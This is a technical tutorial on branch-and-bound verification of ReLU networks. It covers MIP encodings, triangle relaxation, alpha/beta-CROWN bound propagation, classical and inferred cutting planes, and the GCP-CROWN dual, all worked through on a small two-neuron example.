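# Cutting planes and learned conflicts in branch-and-bound verification of ReLU networks

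## ReLU verification, relaxation and branch and bound

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network meets some requirement on every input in a given region. The usual requirement is robustness, which for an image classifier means that no small change to the pixels of a given image changes its label. Testing can find a counterexample, but it cannot prove that none exists, because the region contains infinitely many inputs. A complete verifier determines whether the requirement holds if given enough time, while an incomplete verifier is faster but sometimes ends without an answer.

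Much of this work concerns networks that alternate linear layers with ReLUs (rectified linear units). A neuron's ReLU takes a number a, the pre-activation, and outputs h = max(a, 0), the post-activation. The neuron has two phases. It is active when a ≥ 0, so that h = a, and inactive when a ≤ 0, so that h = 0.

Bunel, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, convert different properties to one form by adding the property to the network as extra final layers. The enlarged network has a single output f(x). For robustness, f is the score of the true label minus the score of a rival label. Verification then means showing that the minimum of f over the input region, usually a box around one input, is at least 0. Any lower bound on the minimum that is at least 0 proves this, so the exact minimum is not needed.

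A network with two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Its inputs x1 and x2 each lie in [−1, 1], and

a1 = x1 + x2,  a2 = x1 − x2,  f = 2.5 − h1 − h2.

Both pre-activations range over [−2, 2]. The output f is lowest where h1 + h2 is largest. If both neurons are active, this sum is a1 + a2 = 2·x1, which is at most 2. If only one is active, the sum is that neuron's pre-activation, which is also at most 2. If neither is active, the sum is 0. The true minimum of f is therefore 0.5, and the property holds. A verifier has to prove such properties on networks with too many cases to check by hand.

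### The encoding and its relaxation

Suppose a verifier has bounds l ≤ a ≤ u for each neuron, valid over the whole input region. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is always active, and if u ≤ 0, it is always inactive. Either way, the neuron is stable and behaves as a linear function. Only the unstable neurons, those with l < 0 < u, make the problem hard, and they can be a small minority. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, report an image classifier with 107,496 ReLUs, of which about 1,900 remained unstable on average.

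For each unstable neuron, Tjeng and colleagues introduce an indicator z, which is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 when it is inactive, and impose

h ≥ 0,  h ≥ a,  h ≤ u·z,  h ≤ a − l(1 − z),  z ∈ {0, 1}.

These constraints describe the ReLU exactly. If z = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0, and the second then forces a ≤ 0. If z = 1, the fourth becomes h ≤ a, so h = a, and the first forces a ≥ 0. Together with the linear layers and the input box, these constraints make verification a mixed-integer program (MIP), a linear optimisation problem in which some variables must take integer values.

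Whole-valued variables are what makes a MIP expensive. The standard relaxation lets every z take any value from 0 to 1, which leaves an ordinary linear program. Its minimum can only be lower than the true one, because every real behaviour of the network still satisfies the constraints. The indicator can also drop out altogether. Multiply h ≤ u·z by −l, multiply h ≤ a − l(1 − z) by u, and add the two. Both factors are positive, the terms in z cancel, and what remains is

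h ≤ u(a − l)/(u − l).

This is the line from (l, 0) to (u, u). Together with h ≥ 0 and h ≥ a, it forms a triangle containing the graph of the ReLU, so this is called the triangle relaxation, or the Planet relaxation after an early verifier. No convex relaxation of a single neuron, considered alone, can be tighter.

In the example, l = −2 and u = 2 for both neurons, so the upper lines are h1 ≤ a1/2 + 1 and h2 ≤ a2/2 + 1. Adding them gives h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2, which can reach 3. The relaxation therefore puts the minimum of f at −0.5, and this bound does not prove the property, even though the property holds by a clear margin.

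The lost 1.0 comes from relaxing each neuron separately. The relaxation attains −0.5 at the input (1, 0), for instance, with a1 = a2 = 1, h1 = h2 = 1.5 and both indicators at 0.75. But wherever x1 = 1, both pre-activations are at least 0 whatever x2 is, so both neurons are active and the real h1 and h2 add up to exactly 2. At (1, 0) each of them is 1. Each triangle allows its neuron the value 1.5 there, and nothing in the linear program connects the two neurons' phases to each other or to the input box. Tjeng and colleagues note more generally that once a pre-activation is a linear function of inputs with known bounds, the encoding is no longer as tight as it could be, and further inequalities can improve it.

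### Bound propagation

Solving a linear program for a large network is slow, and hard to parallelise on a graphics processor (GPU). Bound propagation gets a valid lower bound more cheaply, by carrying one linear inequality backwards through the layers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, describe the procedure. It starts at the output, where f is a linear function of the last layer's post-activations. Each h then gives way to a linear function of its own a, chosen so that the total can only go down:

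- If h has a negative coefficient, the upper line u(a − l)/(u − l) takes its place.
- If h has a positive coefficient, a lower line α·a takes its place, for some slope α between 0 and 1.

The next step replaces each a with its definition in terms of the previous layer, and the two steps repeat until only the inputs remain. A linear function is easy to minimise over a box, because each input goes to whichever end of its range makes the total smaller. In the example, a single pass gives f ≥ 2.5 − (a1/2 + 1) − (a2/2 + 1) = 0.5 − x1, and hence f ≥ −0.5, the same value as the linear program. The same procedure gives the bounds l and u, treating each pre-activation in turn as the output.

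Any slope α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, because max(a, 0) is never below α·a, but some slopes give much better bounds than others. The example has no positive coefficients, so α plays no part in it. Change one sign, to f′ = 2.5 + h1 − h2, and it does. Backward propagation now yields

f′ ≥ 1.5 + (α − 0.5)·x1 + (α + 0.5)·x2.

With α = 1 the bound is −0.5, and with α = 0 it is 0.5, the exact minimum of f′. Xu and colleagues choose the slopes by gradient ascent on the bound, a method known as α-CROWN. The ascent can stop at any step, and the current bound is still sound.

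### Splitting a neuron

When the bound does not prove the property, the verifier can split an unstable neuron by creating two subproblems, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. The neuron is linear in each subproblem, so it needs no relaxation. In the encoding, splitting fixes z at 1 in the active subproblem and at 0 in the inactive one.

A split also adds a constraint on the inputs, a ≥ 0 in one copy and a ≤ 0 in the other, which plain bound propagation cannot use. For example, when neuron 1 is fixed as active in the variant f′, h1 = a1 and the backward pass gives f′ ≥ 1.5 + 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2. The minimum of this bound over the box is −0.5, which is worse than the best bound before the split. It occurs at the corner (−1, −1), which the split rules out because a1 = −2 there.

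β-CROWN, the method that Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, introduced, repairs this with one multiplier β ≥ 0 per split neuron. For a split to active it adds −β·a to the expression during the backward pass; for a split to inactive it adds +β·a. Wherever the split constraint holds the added term is at most 0, so the expression remains a lower bound for any non-negative β. With β = 1 on neuron 1, the bound on f′ becomes 1.5 − 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2, which is at least 0.5, and the subproblem is safe. Gradient ascent tunes the multipliers along with the slopes. Wang and colleagues prove that, with l and u held fixed, the best choice of α and β matches the optimum of the linear program with split constraints, so giving up the solver costs nothing in tightness, at least in principle.

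The multipliers also matter for completeness. Some phases contradict each other, so no input produces them together. Xu and colleagues point out that a search using plain bound propagation cannot recognise subproblems with such contradictions, and so may fail to finish its proof even after splitting every unstable ReLU. Their verifier used a linear-programming solver to check for them. In β-CROWN, the bound on a contradictory subproblem grows without limit as β increases.

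Recomputing l and u for every neuron after every split would tighten the triangles, but it is slow. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues (2025) note in *Clip-and-Verify* that existing implementations usually keep the values from the start of the search. In their example, a network with about 6,200 hidden neurons, 800 to 1,600 of them unstable, a full recomputation can take 10 seconds per subproblem.

### The branch-and-bound loop

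Branch and bound puts splitting and bounding together:

1. Start a list holding the original problem, with no phases fixed.
2. Take a subproblem from the list, choose an unstable neuron that it leaves free, and create the two children.
3. Compute a lower bound for each child. Discard a child whose bound is at least 0, since it contains no counterexample; such a child is a verified subproblem. Put any other child on the list.
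4. Stop with a proof when the list is empty, or with a refutation as soon as some concrete input gives f < 0.

The loop always ends, because once every unstable neuron in a subproblem is fixed, nothing in it is relaxed and its minimum can be computed exactly. If that minimum is negative, the input that attains it violates the property.

For the example, the search goes as follows.

| Node | Fixed phases | Lower bound on f | Outcome |
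|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | −0.5 | split neuron 1 |
| 2 | 1 inactive | 0.5 | verified |
| 3 | 1 active | −0.5 | split neuron 2 |
| 4 | 1 active, 2 active | 0.5 | verified |
| 5 | 1 active, 2 inactive | 0.5 | verified |

At node 2, h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 2, so f ≥ 0.5 without further splitting. At node 3, the relaxation still allows h2 = 1 at the corner (1, 1), where a2 is 0 and h1 is 2, so the bound does not change. Splitting neuron 2 removes that slack. The tree has five nodes, three of them verified leaves.

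Verifiers use a heuristic to choose which neuron to split, and the choice of heuristic can affect how many branches they need. Bunel and colleagues proposed BaBSR, which scores each free neuron by quickly estimating how much splitting it would raise the bound. A later rule, filtered smart branching (FSB), takes a few of the best candidates and computes the bounds that result from splitting each one. On one set of 100 properties of an image classifier, Wang and colleagues needed about 510,000 branches per property with BaBSR and about 208,000 with FSB, using β-CROWN for the bounds both times.

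Those counts are much higher than the roughly 1,000 branches that the older BaBSR verifier averaged with a linear-programming solver, partly because BaBSR often ran out of time before it could make more. It took 2,368 seconds on average and hit the one-hour limit on 36% of the properties, while β-CROWN with FSB took 118 seconds and hit it on 3%. β-CROWN's bounds are fast enough to compute that it finishes sooner despite the extra branches. Hardware also helps. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the α,β-CROWN verifier evaluates thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. That verifier, which combines all the methods above with cutting planes, placed first among thirteen tools in the 2026 edition of the field's annual competition, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of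 Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026).

### Why the tree grows, and what the search throws away

Every split turns one subproblem into two. With U unstable neurons there are 2^U combinations of phases, and a tree that splits all of them along every path has 2^(U+1) − 1 nodes. For two neurons, the full tree has seven nodes, but the example needed only five because node 2 closed early. For 1,900 unstable neurons, 2^U has more than 570 digits. No improvement to the loop is expected to remove this worst case, since the underlying problem is NP-hard, as *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) notes.

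Branch and bound can finish in practice because most branches close near the root. Tjeng and colleagues counted the nodes their MIP solver explored for a robustly trained digit classifier under fairly large perturbations. The median was 0, so at least half the images needed no branching, but the mean was 306 and the worst image took 185,500. Most of the computation goes into the hard instances. A slightly better bound near the root can save much of that work, because each subproblem that closes with k neurons still free removes up to 2^k combinations at once.

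Zhou, Brix and colleagues (2024) observe in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* that standard branch and bound passes no information from verified branches to unverified ones. It discards each verified subproblem, and the next one starts from its own fixed phases and the same relaxation as before.

Adding an irrelevant neuron to the example shows how branch and bound can repeat work. The extended network has a third input x3 in [−1, 1] and a third neuron with a3 = x3, whose output has weight 0 in f. Neuron 3 is unstable but has no effect on f. If the search splits it first, it must build the same five-node tree twice, once with neuron 3 active and once with it inactive, for eleven nodes in all. Both halves must prove that no counterexample has neuron 1 inactive. With ten such neurons split first, the count is 6,143. A sensible heuristic would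 not split a neuron of weight exactly 0, but in a trained network many neurons have a small effect, and it is not always possible to predict which of them a proof will need. A cut, a linear inequality added to the relaxation, could encode the result about neuron 1 from one half of the tree so that the other half does not have to prove it again.

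## Which inequalities may be added, and where they hold

In the example, the verifier proved at node 2 that no counterexample has neuron 1 inactive. As an inequality on the indicator, this is z1 ≥ 1. Adding it to the relaxation removes every input with x1 + x2 < 0, which is half of the input box. The inequality is false for those inputs. At (−1, 0), for instance, both neurons are inactive and f is 2.5. It is still safe to add because f is at least 0.5 on every input it removes.

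The usual standard in integer programming is stricter. Anderson, Huchette and colleagues (2018), in *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks*, call an inequality valid if it holds at every point that satisfies the original constraints with integer indicators. A classical cut therefore keeps every input, along with the pre-activations, post-activations and phases that the network produces for it. It can remove only points that the relaxation adds, such as the one with h1 = h2 = 1.5 at the input (1, 0).

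### Why a cut may remove real inputs

With classical cuts, the minimum of the relaxation is still a lower bound on the true minimum of f. This may not hold with an inferred cut, which can remove inputs for which an earlier step has already proved f ≥ 0. But if the minimum p of the relaxation after the cut is at least 0, the property still holds everywhere, because f ≥ p ≥ 0 for every remaining input.

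The number p itself can be too high, though. Take the variant f′ = 2.5 + h1 − h2 again, whose true minimum is 0.5, at (1, −1). With neuron 2 active, f′ is at least 2.5 − a2 and hence at least 0.5, so that case is verified and its cut is z2 ≤ 0. The cut forces h2 to 0, and the relaxation now gives 2.5, five times the true minimum. All that follows from the 2.5 is that f′ is never negative. (If p comes out negative, it is still a correct lower bound, because the removed inputs all have values of at least 0.)

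In the extreme case, the cuts together exclude every point. The three verified leaves of the five-node tree for f give the cuts z1 ≥ 1, z1 + z2 ≤ 1 and z2 ≥ z1. The first forces z1 to 1, so the second requires z2 ≤ 0 and the third requires z2 ≥ 1. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, which here counts as a finished proof.

Zhou and colleagues define a cut in the classical way, but then infer from a verified subproblem that two neurons "cannot simultaneously be in the inactive regime". This is true of counterexamples, but ordinary inputs can often make both neurons inactive. They label a verified subproblem UNSAT because the search for a violating input has no solution there. The inferred cuts meet the classical definition if the constraint f < 0 is added to the encoding, because every integer-feasible point of the enlarged program is then a counterexample, and the cuts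 remove none of them.

A verifier can reuse a classical cut for any property over the same input region because the cut describes the network, but an inferred cut is specific to one f. Proving an image classifier robust may require comparing the true label with nine rivals, each with its own f, and a cut inferred for one rival may remove counterexamples for another. If a verifier recomputes l and u with an inferred cut in place, the new bounds and any later cuts built from them hold only where a counterexample could still exist.

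Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* that their bounding procedure works for any linear constraint, whether or not it is a valid cut. Because the bound computation does not check whether an inequality is valid, soundness depends entirely on how the verifier obtained it.

### Global and local cuts

A cut may also hold in only part of the search tree. An inequality derived with the root's values of l and u holds in every subproblem, because each subproblem covers part of the original input region. A split can tighten those values, and an inequality derived from the tighter values holds only below that split.

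Suppose the example has another neuron, with a4 = x1 − 0.5 and weight 0 in f. Fixing it as inactive leaves x1 ≤ 0.5. The largest possible pre-activation of neuron 1 drops from 2 to 1.5, so the encoding's constraint h1 ≤ 2·z1 tightens to h1 ≤ 1.5·z1. The sum h1 + h2 also cannot exceed 1.5, which gives f ≥ 1 in this branch. In the other branch, x1 can reach 1 and the sum can reach 2.

Reusing h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5 in that other branch can produce a false proof. If the constant in f were 1.7 instead of 2.5, the true minimum would be −0.3, and the input (1, 0) would be a counterexample. With the cut, the relaxation gives a minimum of at least 1.7 − 1.5 = 0.2, so the verifier would report that the property holds.

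An indicator can make the local cut global:

h1 + h2 ≤ 1.5 + 0.5·z4.

This inequality reduces to the local cut when neuron 4 is inactive. When neuron 4 is active, its right-hand side is 2, which is correct for the whole box. Because the inequality now includes the condition on neuron 4, it can be added anywhere in the tree. Inferred cuts also become global when they include their conditions. At node 4, the verifier proved the case in which neurons 1 and 2 are both active. Below node 3, where neuron 1 is already active, the resulting cut is z2 ≤ 0. Elsewhere the cut must also include z1, which gives z1 + z2 ≤ 1.

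Most implementations keep the root's bounds l and u throughout the search, so classical cuts built from them are global, and the verifier doesn't need to track where each one holds. However, their coefficients stay as loose as they were at the root.

### One neuron with many inputs

A neuron's pre-activation a is a weighted sum of inputs, each with a known range, but the triangle treats a as a single number and ignores which inputs produced it. At (1, −1) in the example, a1 is 0, and the triangle allows h1 to be 1. A relaxation that took the inputs into account would allow only 0, because (1, −1) is a corner of the box and no mixture of other points in the box can produce it. Anderson and colleagues show that this error grows with the number of inputs. It can reach γn/2 for a neuron that sums n inputs, each between −γ and γ, when n is even.

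They remove it with a family of inequalities. Let the neuron have weights w_i and bias b. Let L_i be the end of input i's range that makes w_i·x_i smallest, and U_i the end that makes it largest. Then for every subset I of the inputs,

h ≤ b·z + Σ_{i in I} w_i·(x_i − L_i·(1 − z)) + Σ_{i not in I} w_i·U_i·z.

This is a classical cut because it holds for both values of z. With z = 1, the right-hand side is a with some of its terms replaced by their largest possible values, so it is at least a. With z = 0, it is a sum of terms w_i·(x_i − L_i), none of which can be negative. If I contains all inputs, the inequality becomes h ≤ a − l(1 − z), and if I is empty, it becomes h ≤ u·z, with l and u computed from the input ranges. Both of these are already in the encoding. For a neuron with n inputs, the other 2^n − 2 subsets give new inequalities. Together with the encoding, these give the tightest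 possible linear relaxation of one neuron whose inputs lie in a box, and Anderson and colleagues prove that none of them is redundant.

A neuron with n inputs has 2^n of these inequalities, too many to list when n is in the hundreds, but the most violated one is easy to find. Each input contributes one of two terms to the right-hand side, depending on whether it belongs to I, and the choice for one input does not affect the others. The verifier can therefore take the smaller term for each input, which needs only n comparisons.

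For the example, start from the relaxation's optimum at (1, 0), where h1 = 1.5 and z1 = 0.75. If x1 is in I, it contributes 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, and otherwise 0.75, so it stays out. For x2 the two terms are 0.25 and 0.75, so it goes in. The total is 1, less than 1.5, which means the relaxed point violates the inequality. Written out, the terms in z cancel and it reads

h1 ≤ 1 + x2.

The same steps for neuron 2 give h2 ≤ 1 − x2. Adding the two cuts gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, so f ≥ 0.5, which proves the property at the root without splitting.

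The family rarely works as well on larger networks, but it can still help a great deal. Anderson and colleagues tested it on a digit classifier with 692 ReLUs and 100 robustness problems, using the commercial MIP solver Gurobi with a limit of 30 minutes. With no cuts, every problem timed out. With Gurobi's own cuts, 79 timed out and the average time was 1,233 seconds. Replacing Gurobi's cuts with the new family reduced the average to 174 seconds. On a second network, trained to have sparser weights, the average fell from 435 seconds to 9. These averages are geometric means, which give less weight to the slowest problems. They also tried an encoding that is equally tight for each neuron and has no exponential family, but needs an extra copy of the neuron's inputs. It averaged 890 seconds on the first network. The networks were small and the solver dates from 2018, so the ratios may not carry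 over to current networks and solvers.

A general solver is also too slow for much larger networks, and De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, moved the family to the GPU. Their method gives each inequality a multiplier and raises the bound by gradient ascent, much as β-CROWN does for split constraints. Most of the multipliers can stay at 0 and take up no memory. The solver, called Active Set, works as follows:

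1. Optimise the multipliers of the basic encoding only.
2. Minimise the resulting expression over h and z. This takes no linear-programming solver, because each variable simply goes to one end of its range.
3. At that point, find the most violated inequality for each neuron by the comparison rule, and give it a multiplier.
4. Continue the ascent with the larger set, and repeat steps 2 and 3 after a fixed number of iterations.

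The point in step 2 is generally not the optimum of the current linear program, so Active Set may add different inequalities from those a conventional solver would. De Palma and colleagues accept this because waiting for the exact optimum would lose the speed advantage. They report better bounds than an off-the-shelf solver in about a tenth of the time. Memory and time per iteration both grow with the active set. If memory runs out, they offer a second solver that stores only certain sums of the multipliers, but it has to cap the multipliers, which may loosen the bounds somewhat.

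Many branch-and-bound subproblems can be resolved with a bound that takes little compute, so De Palma and colleagues use the tighter relaxation adaptively rather than everywhere. They also warn against dropping the basic constraints h ≤ u·z and h ≤ a − l(1 − z). The coefficients of the new family come from the ranges of the neuron's inputs, but bound propagation often gives a verifier better values of l and u. Without the basic constraints for those better values, the new relaxation can be looser than the triangle relaxation.

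### Several neurons at once

The inequality h1 + h2 ≤ 2 relates two neurons, but the example did not need a multi-neuron method to find it, because it is the sum of two single-neuron cuts. Looking at both neurons together gives something stronger. Depending on the phases, h1 + h2 equals 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2·x1. Over the input box none of these exceeds x1 + 1, so

h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1.

The single-neuron cuts do not imply this. At (0, 0) they allow h1 = h2 = 1, because each neuron can separately take the value 1 as an average over two opposite corners of the box. The two averages use different corners, however, so no single mixture of inputs produces both values, and joint constraints rule such combinations out.

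Whether that helps depends on the output. For f, both versions give 0.5. The output g = 1.5 + x1 − h1 − h2 also has a true minimum of 0.5, but the triangles give only g ≥ −0.5. The full single-neuron family gives no better bound, since the point with h1 = h2 = 1 at (0, 0) satisfies every constraint in it. The joint constraint gives g ≥ 0.5.

A group of k neurons can have up to 2^k combinations of phases, so practical methods work with small groups and approximate the joint constraints. PRIMA, by Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2022), builds constraints of this type, and MN-BaB, by Ferrari, Müller and colleagues (2022), uses them within branch and bound. Tighter relaxations have not always led to more verified images. Zhou and colleagues compare verifiers on four CIFAR-10 image classifiers for which MN-BaB results exist, and β-CROWN, which has no multi-neuron constraints, verified more images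 on all four. On one of them, β-CROWN verified 42.5% of images with a limit of 200 seconds per image, while MN-BaB verified 35% with a limit of 600 seconds. The two verifiers differ in more than their relaxations, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the constraints. A plausible reason for such results, given by Zhang and colleagues, is that handling the extra constraints has often required a linear-programming solver, which is slower than bound propagation.

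### Phases that exclude each other

A cut can also involve only the indicators. Add a fifth neuron to the example, with a5 = −x1 − 0.5, alongside neuron 4 with a4 = x1 − 0.5. Both are unstable over the input box. Neuron 4 is active only if x1 ≥ 0.5 and neuron 5 only if x1 ≤ −0.5, so they can never be active together:

z4 + z5 ≤ 1.

A verifier can detect that the two neurons are never both active without trying inputs, because their pre-activations always add up to −1 and two non-negative numbers cannot have a negative sum. The other impossible pairs of states have equally simple cuts. If two neurons cannot both be inactive, then z + z′ ≥ 1, and if the first can be active only when the second is, then z ≤ z′.

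Botoeva, Kouvaros and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Verification of ReLU-Based Neural Networks via Dependency Analysis*, built the verifier Venus around such dependencies. Venus passes them to a MIP solver as callback cuts, according to *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021). A callback is a routine that the solver runs during its search, so it can add cuts while the solver is branching. A later version of Venus also uses the dependencies to choose where to branch.

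In the small example, this cut does not improve the bound at the root. All values of x1, h4 and h5 that the two triangles allow remain feasible with z4 = 2·h4 and z5 = 2·h5, because these indicators never add up to more than 1. The cut helps after a split. Once neuron 4 is active, x1 is at least 0.5, but the triangle with the root's l and u still allows h5 to reach 0.125. The cut forces z5 to 0, and therefore h5 to 0. One split thus fixes both neurons, and a full tree over the pair shrinks from seven nodes to five.

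Dependency cuts look much like inferred cuts, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, but they are justified differently. A dependency cut is classical because no input produces the phases it forbids. Neurons 1 and 2 have no such dependency. Their pre-activations can take any combination of signs within the input box, so analyzing the network alone would not rule out any combination of their phases. The cut z1 ≥ 1 exists only because of what f requires.

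### What these families leave out

The single-neuron family relates a neuron to its direct inputs, the post-activations of the previous layer. Multi-neuron constraints usually cover a small group of neurons within one layer. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier tightened relaxations in general as involving one or a few neurons, in a single layer or two adjacent layers.

Relaxation errors in a deep network can span more layers than any single-neuron inequality covers. Suppose a certain neuron in the fifth layer is always inactive when a certain neuron in the first layer is active. If z and z′ are the indicators that these neurons are active, the inequality z + z′ ≤ 1 expresses this exactly, but no inequality in the single-neuron family contains both indicators. The relaxation can only approximate the connection through the layers in between, and each unstable neuron along the way adds slack.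 Solver-generated cuts can combine variables from any layers, but bound propagation in its usual form cannot use them.

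## Computing bounds with arbitrary linear constraints

GCP-CROWN (GCP stands for "general cutting planes"), the bounding method that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2022, removes this restriction. It lets bound propagation use any linear inequality over the network's variables, including one that relates a neuron in the fifth layer to a neuron in the first. As with splits in β-CROWN, each cut gets a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds a term to the expression the verifier carries backwards.

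Take the cut h1 + h2 ≤ 2 in the example, and add β·(h1 + h2 − 2) to f. Wherever the cut holds, the added term is at most 0, so

f ≥ 2.5 − 2β − (1 − β)(h1 + h2).

Ordinary bound propagation can now compute the rest. When β ≤ 1, neither post-activation has a positive coefficient, so bound propagation replaces both with their upper lines. These lines give h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 2 ≤ 3, so the bound is 2.5 − 2β − 3(1 − β) = −0.5 + β. When β > 1, the coefficients are positive, so bound propagation uses the lower lines α·a instead. The best slope is then α = 0, which gives a bound of 2.5 − 2β.

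The bound therefore rises from −0.5 at β = 0 to 0.5 at β = 1, then falls twice as fast. At β = 1 it equals the true minimum of f, and the verifier proves the property without branching.

### The general form of a cut

Layer i of the network computes a^(i) = W^(i)·h^(i−1) + b^(i), where h^(0) is the input x, and f is the only pre-activation in the last layer, L. With one cut per row, a set of cuts has the form

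Σ_i ( H^(i)·a^(i) + G^(i)·h^(i) + Q^(i)·z^(i) ) ≤ d,  for i from 1 to L − 1.

The matrices H, G and Q hold the coefficients of the pre-activations, post-activations and indicators, and d holds the right-hand sides. For h1 + h2 ≤ 2, the row of G is (1, 1), d is 2, and H and Q are 0. For z4 + z5 ≤ 1, only Q and d are non-zero. A cut that links an indicator in the first layer to one in the fifth has one non-zero entry in Q^(1) and another in Q^(5).

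Earlier bound propagation methods could not include Q, because they start from the triangle relaxation, which has already eliminated z. The triangle relaxation ensures only that, for each neuron separately, some value of z is consistent with its a and h. A cut such as z1 + z2 ≤ 1 constrains two neurons' indicators jointly, which a relaxation without indicators cannot express directly.

We can sometimes work out by hand what such a cut implies for the other variables. In the example, h1 ≤ 2·z1 and h2 ≤ 2·z2, so z1 + z2 ≤ 1 implies h1 + h2 ≤ 2. But eliminating the indicators from a large set of cuts can produce an enormous number of inequalities. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by starting from the relaxed mixed-integer encoding and keeping all its indicators.

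A cut can also include the inputs. For example, Section 2's joint constraint h1 + h2 ≤ x1 + 1 includes x1, and it gives a short proof for the output g = 1.5 + x1 − h1 − h2. Adding h1 + h2 − x1 − 1 to g, which means choosing β = 1, cancels every variable and leaves a lower bound of 0.5.

### Deriving the dual

The general rule comes from the dual of the relaxation, which is a second optimisation problem. The derivation starts by giving every constraint a multiplier, and these multipliers are the variables of the dual.

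| Constraint | Multiplier |
|---|---|
| a^(i) = W^(i)·h^(i−1) + b^(i) | ν^(i), of either sign |
| h ≥ 0 | μ ≥ 0 |
| h ≥ a | τ ≥ 0 |
| h ≤ u·z | γ ≥ 0 |
| h ≤ a − l(1 − z) | π ≥ 0 |
| the cuts | β ≥ 0 |

Only unstable neurons need the multipliers μ, τ, γ and π, because a stable neuron has h = a or h = 0 and no indicator. To form the Lagrangian, we rearrange each inequality into the form "expression ≤ 0", multiply the expression by its multiplier, and add the result to f. We also add ν^(i) times (a^(i) − W^(i)·h^(i−1) − b^(i)) for the equations of each layer i.

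Maximising the Lagrangian over the multipliers gives f at a point that satisfies every constraint and infinity at a point that violates one. The minimum of the relaxation is therefore the minimum of this maximum over all points. In a linear program with a finite minimum, exchanging the minimum and maximum does not change the result (strong duality). After the exchange, the multipliers are chosen first, and the inner problem is to minimise a linear expression with x in its box, z between 0 and 1, and a and h free.

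If a free variable had a non-zero coefficient, the inner minimum would be minus infinity, so the coefficients of a and h must all be 0. These conditions determine ν from the output back to the input, starting with ν^(L) = −1 at the last layer. In general, ν is the negative of the pre-activation's coefficient in ordinary bound propagation.

For a neuron in an earlier layer, let s be the amount that arrives from the next layer, which is the sum of ν·w over the neurons it feeds, where w is the weight of each connection. Let H, G and Q without superscripts be this neuron's coefficients in the cuts, so β·H is a sum over all cuts.

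- If the neuron is stable and active, h = a, and ν = s − β·(H + G).
- If it is stable and inactive, h = 0, and ν = −β·H.
- If it is unstable, the coefficient of a gives ν = π − τ − β·H. The coefficient of h gives (π + γ) − (μ + τ) = ν̂, where ν̂ = s − β·G.

The only remaining variable for each unstable neuron is its indicator z, which has coefficient β·Q − u·γ − l·π. Since z lies between 0 and 1, the minimum is at z = 1 if the coefficient is negative and at z = 0 otherwise, so z contributes the smaller of the coefficient and 0. The encoding also contributes the constant l·π.

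### Eliminating the remaining multipliers

With four multipliers per unstable neuron, the dual is still awkward to optimise on a GPU. Zhang and colleagues use the sign of ν̂ to reduce them to one parameter, α. Here [ν̂]+ denotes max(ν̂, 0) and [ν̂]− denotes max(−ν̂, 0).

If ν̂ is negative, h has a positive coefficient and needs a lower bound. The rule sets π and γ to 0, τ to α·[ν̂]− and μ to (1 − α)·[ν̂]−. These values give the usual lower line α·a.

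If ν̂ is positive, h needs an upper bound. The rule sets μ and τ to 0, which means that π and γ must add up to ν̂. Substituting γ = ν̂ − π turns the coefficient of z into

β·Q − u·ν̂ + (u − l)·π.

While this coefficient is negative, increasing π by 1 raises the neuron's contribution by u: the z term gains u − l and the constant changes by l, which is negative. Once the coefficient reaches 0, the z term has nothing more to gain, and any further increase only lowers the constant. The best π is therefore the value that makes the coefficient exactly 0, or the nearest value between 0 and ν̂. For either sign of ν̂, this gives

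π = (u·[ν̂]+ − β·Q)/(u − l), clipped to the range from 0 to [ν̂]+,

and the backward rule for an unstable neuron becomes

ν = π − α·[ν̂]− − β·H.

The neuron also adds a constant r to the bound:

- r = l·π when β·Q lies between l·[ν̂]+ and u·[ν̂]+;
- r = 0 when β·Q is above that range;
- r = β·Q when it is below.

Finally, the inputs. If the box contains every x within ε of a centre x0 in each coordinate, the complete lower bound is

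B = −ν^(1)·W^(1)·x0 − ε·‖ν^(1)·W^(1)‖₁ − Σ_i ν^(i)·b^(i) − β·d + Σ r,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of a vector's entries. The first two terms are just the minimum of a linear function over a box. If a cut includes inputs, its coefficients times β join those of x before this minimisation. One backward pass computes all of B, with no linear-programming solver.

A cut on indicators alone shows what the Q term does. Take z1 + z2 ≤ 1, the cut from node 4 of the search tree. Here ν̂ = 1 and β·Q = β for each neuron, so π = (2 − β)/4 as long as β is at most 2. Each neuron contributes r = −2π. Since both neurons have ν = π, the coefficients of x2 cancel and the input term is also −2π. The total is

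B = 2.5 − β − 6π = −0.5 + β/2.

The bound reaches 0.5 at β = 2. For larger β, π stays at 0 and the bound falls as 2.5 − β. Adding this one cut therefore closes the rest of the tree, even though the cut contains neither h nor a. The cut works because increasing β lowers π, which sets the slope of the upper line.

### Misprints in the published formulas

Anyone implementing this rule from the papers has to be careful with the signs. Zhang and colleagues' theorem prints the numerator of π as u·[ν̂]+ + β·Q, but the sign before β·Q should be a minus, and the constant r has the same error. The minus follows from their Lemma A.1, which solves the problem for a generic term +q, because the proof applies the lemma with q = −β·Q. Zhou and colleagues' 2024 paper on inferred cuts prints the formula with the minus.

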